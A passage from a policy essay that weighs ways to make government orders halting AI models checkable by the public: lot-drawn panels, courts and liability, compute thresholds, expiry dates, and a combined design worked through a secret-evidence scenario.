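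Assemblies also take months to learn a subject, and a model may be out of date by the time they report. They suit lasting questions, such as how sure officials must be before they order a halt, or how long officials may keep the evidence secret.

A smaller panel could review individual cases. The United States already lets people chosen by lot hear secret evidence. Federal grand juries of 16 to 23 citizens decide in private whether a prosecutor has enough evidence to bring charges. In 2010 they refused to approve charges in 11 of about 162,000 cases. Prosecutors drop weak cases beforehand, so the figure doesn't prove that jurors approve whatever they see, but jurors hear little besides the prosecutor's side. A panel reviewing AI halt orders would need one person to argue for the developer and another to argue for a stricter order.

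### Courts and liability

A court can cancel a regulator's decision, or make a company pay for harm whatever the regulator thought of its product.

When a decision rests on secret evidence, it is hard to let the other side answer it. Under the EU's rules, the Commission sends a developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's own staff see the documents with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts may normally read the whole file, but they must not share its contents with anyone else, including the developer. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold some documents even from them. Britain has a similar arrangement for national security cases, in which a lawyer with security clearance sees the secret evidence and argues for someone who can't see it.

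All of this protects the developer. Under the same regulation, a company that builds its product on a model can complain about the model's developer, and the Commission must hear the company before dropping the case. A citizen who thinks the Commission let a dangerous model through has no comparable right to be heard or to see the file. If the developer settles, outsiders may never learn how strong the evidence was.

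A judge's willingness to look at the evidence also matters a great deal. In 1948 an American military aircraft crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The government refused to hand over the accident report, arguing that it would reveal military secrets. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this argument without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the equipment. Any law on AI halts should therefore require a judge to read the evidence, not merely permit it.

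Victims can sue over harm without the regulator's cooperation. The court makes the company hand over internal documents, and other companies take more care because they or their insurers might have to pay. The documents can matter more than the money. When American states sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s, the cases put millions of pages about what the companies had known into public archives. Those records gave people far better grounds for distrusting the industry and for judging the officials who had left it alone.

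Liability is weakest against the worst dangers. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and victims may be unable to prove that a particular model helped an attacker. It also applies only after the harm is done. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed AI liability directive. A separate directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, as they are for other products. It covers injuries and property damage, and should help people hurt by a faulty product more than victims of a cyberattack in which somebody misused a model.

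### Narrow powers with published triggers and expiry dates

A legislature can also reduce the need for trust by listing in advance the conditions under which the regulator may act, what it may do and when its power ends. Anyone can then ask whether the conditions were met and whether any order ended on time.

A compute threshold is the simplest trigger, because it is a number. The developer calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of full speed for 30 days, perform about 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take 100,000 of these chips. Sales and electricity records show roughly how many chips a company has, but not which of its projects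 used them.

The threshold is useful only if it catches the dangerous models, and the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released this year with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company has clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training. A law that covered only models above 10^26 operations would miss most of these models.

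Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has drawn the same conclusion. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his view that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. His claim deserves some caution because the models involved were OpenAI's, and he acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

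Any fixed threshold will go out of date. If better methods made training three times as efficient every year, a threshold would have to fall tenfold about every two years to keep covering equally capable models. The EU partly avoids this problem because its Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk. This covers more models but relies on the official judgement that a fixed threshold was supposed to replace.

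Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

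Outsiders also can't check these numbers unless companies keep records. The disclosure about Claude was voluntary, and developers usually keep such figures secret from their competitors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, with the hours used and the type of work, so that auditors can check how much computing goes into making models more capable. They argue that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. No developer has tried this yet, so the 6% is an estimate.

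A sensible compromise is to use a numerical threshold to decide which developers must admit testers, and to require a finding about what the model can do before anyone can order a halt. If the threshold were set too low, a developer with a harmless model would face only some paperwork and a visit from testers.

The EU's power to halt models is much broader. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The July regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. The case must be urgent, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must find at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. The regulation sets no time limit on such an order. A developer can challenge it in court,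 but nobody has to vote to keep it in place.

Expiry dates work, though slowly. The US Congress put one on the power to collect business records in the Patriot Act of 2001. It renewed the power several times before it lapsed in March 2020, when the two houses and the president couldn't agree on another renewal. The expiry date forced repeated public arguments about the power, and those led to some restrictions.

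### A halt on secret evidence

Suppose a government tester finds that a popular model, asked in a certain way, will guide someone with modest training through making a virus more dangerous. Publishing the questions and answers would let anyone get the same help. The regulator orders the developer to withdraw the model that evening and publishes one paragraph of explanation. The developer's chief executive recently criticised the president, and a citizen who voted for the opposition suspects revenge.

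Under current EU rules, this citizen would learn very little. The Commission could block the model immediately, and even the developer's lawyers would have no right to see the file until the Commission sent its preliminary findings, possibly much later. The table shows how much more each design would let the citizen check.

| Design | What the citizen could check | What the citizen would still take on trust |
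|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator | How its board got their jobs, and whether any member resigned or dissented | That the board understood the evidence and wasn't favouring a rival company |
| Outside testers | Who they are, who pays them, whether they support the halt, and what kinds of evidence they had to leave out | That they were competent and nobody put pressure on them |
| Several separate bodies | Whether agencies in other countries, with their own access to the model, reached the same conclusion | That they did their own tests, and that their governments had no reason to go along |
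| Citizens' panel | That the organisers drew the names by lot, and how the members voted | That the members heard both sides and could follow the biology |
| Courts | That a judge read the file, and the open part of the ruling | That the judge didn't simply defer to the specialists |
| Narrow power | Whether the order names a trigger in the law, and whether it ended on time | That the model really met the trigger |

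A country could combine these designs. On the first evening, the regulator would name the legal trigger and the date on which the order expires, say in 21 days. It would also publish a digital fingerprint of the evidence file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Within days, two foreign agencies and testers chosen by lot from a licensed list would repeat the test on the model and publish a yes-or-no result. A judge would read the file and hear a lawyer with clearance argue for the developer. The order would lapse on the 21st day unless legislators extended it by a majority large enough to need some opposition votes.

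Once the developer had fixed the model, or after a fixed number of years, the regulator would release as much of the file as it safely could and let a few outside specialists read the rest. The specialists could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten the file in the meantime. A regulator that knows outsiders will examine the file has less reason to invent evidence. The citizen would have to wait, and some evidence about viruses may never be safe to publish.

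After several halts, people could also judge the regulator by its record, such as how many of its orders the foreign testers and the judges had supported. No such record would exist at the first halt, when people would need it most.

The citizen in this example could rule out the crudest abuses, such as a halt with no evidence, because too many people with different loyalties would have to join in. An honest mistake that everybody shared would be much harder to rule out. For example, all the testers might judge an answer dangerous even though it would fail in a laboratory, because nobody would try it out. If that later became clear, the developer could at least sue for compensation.

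These checks would also work much better against a wrongful halt than against a wrongful approval. A halt takes away something people use, so the developer, the press and users would demand an explanation. If the same tester had reported the same danger and the regulator had done nothing, there would be no order to expire or for the developer to challenge in court. The public would find out only if the testers had the right to publish their warning, or if somebody used the model to cause harm.
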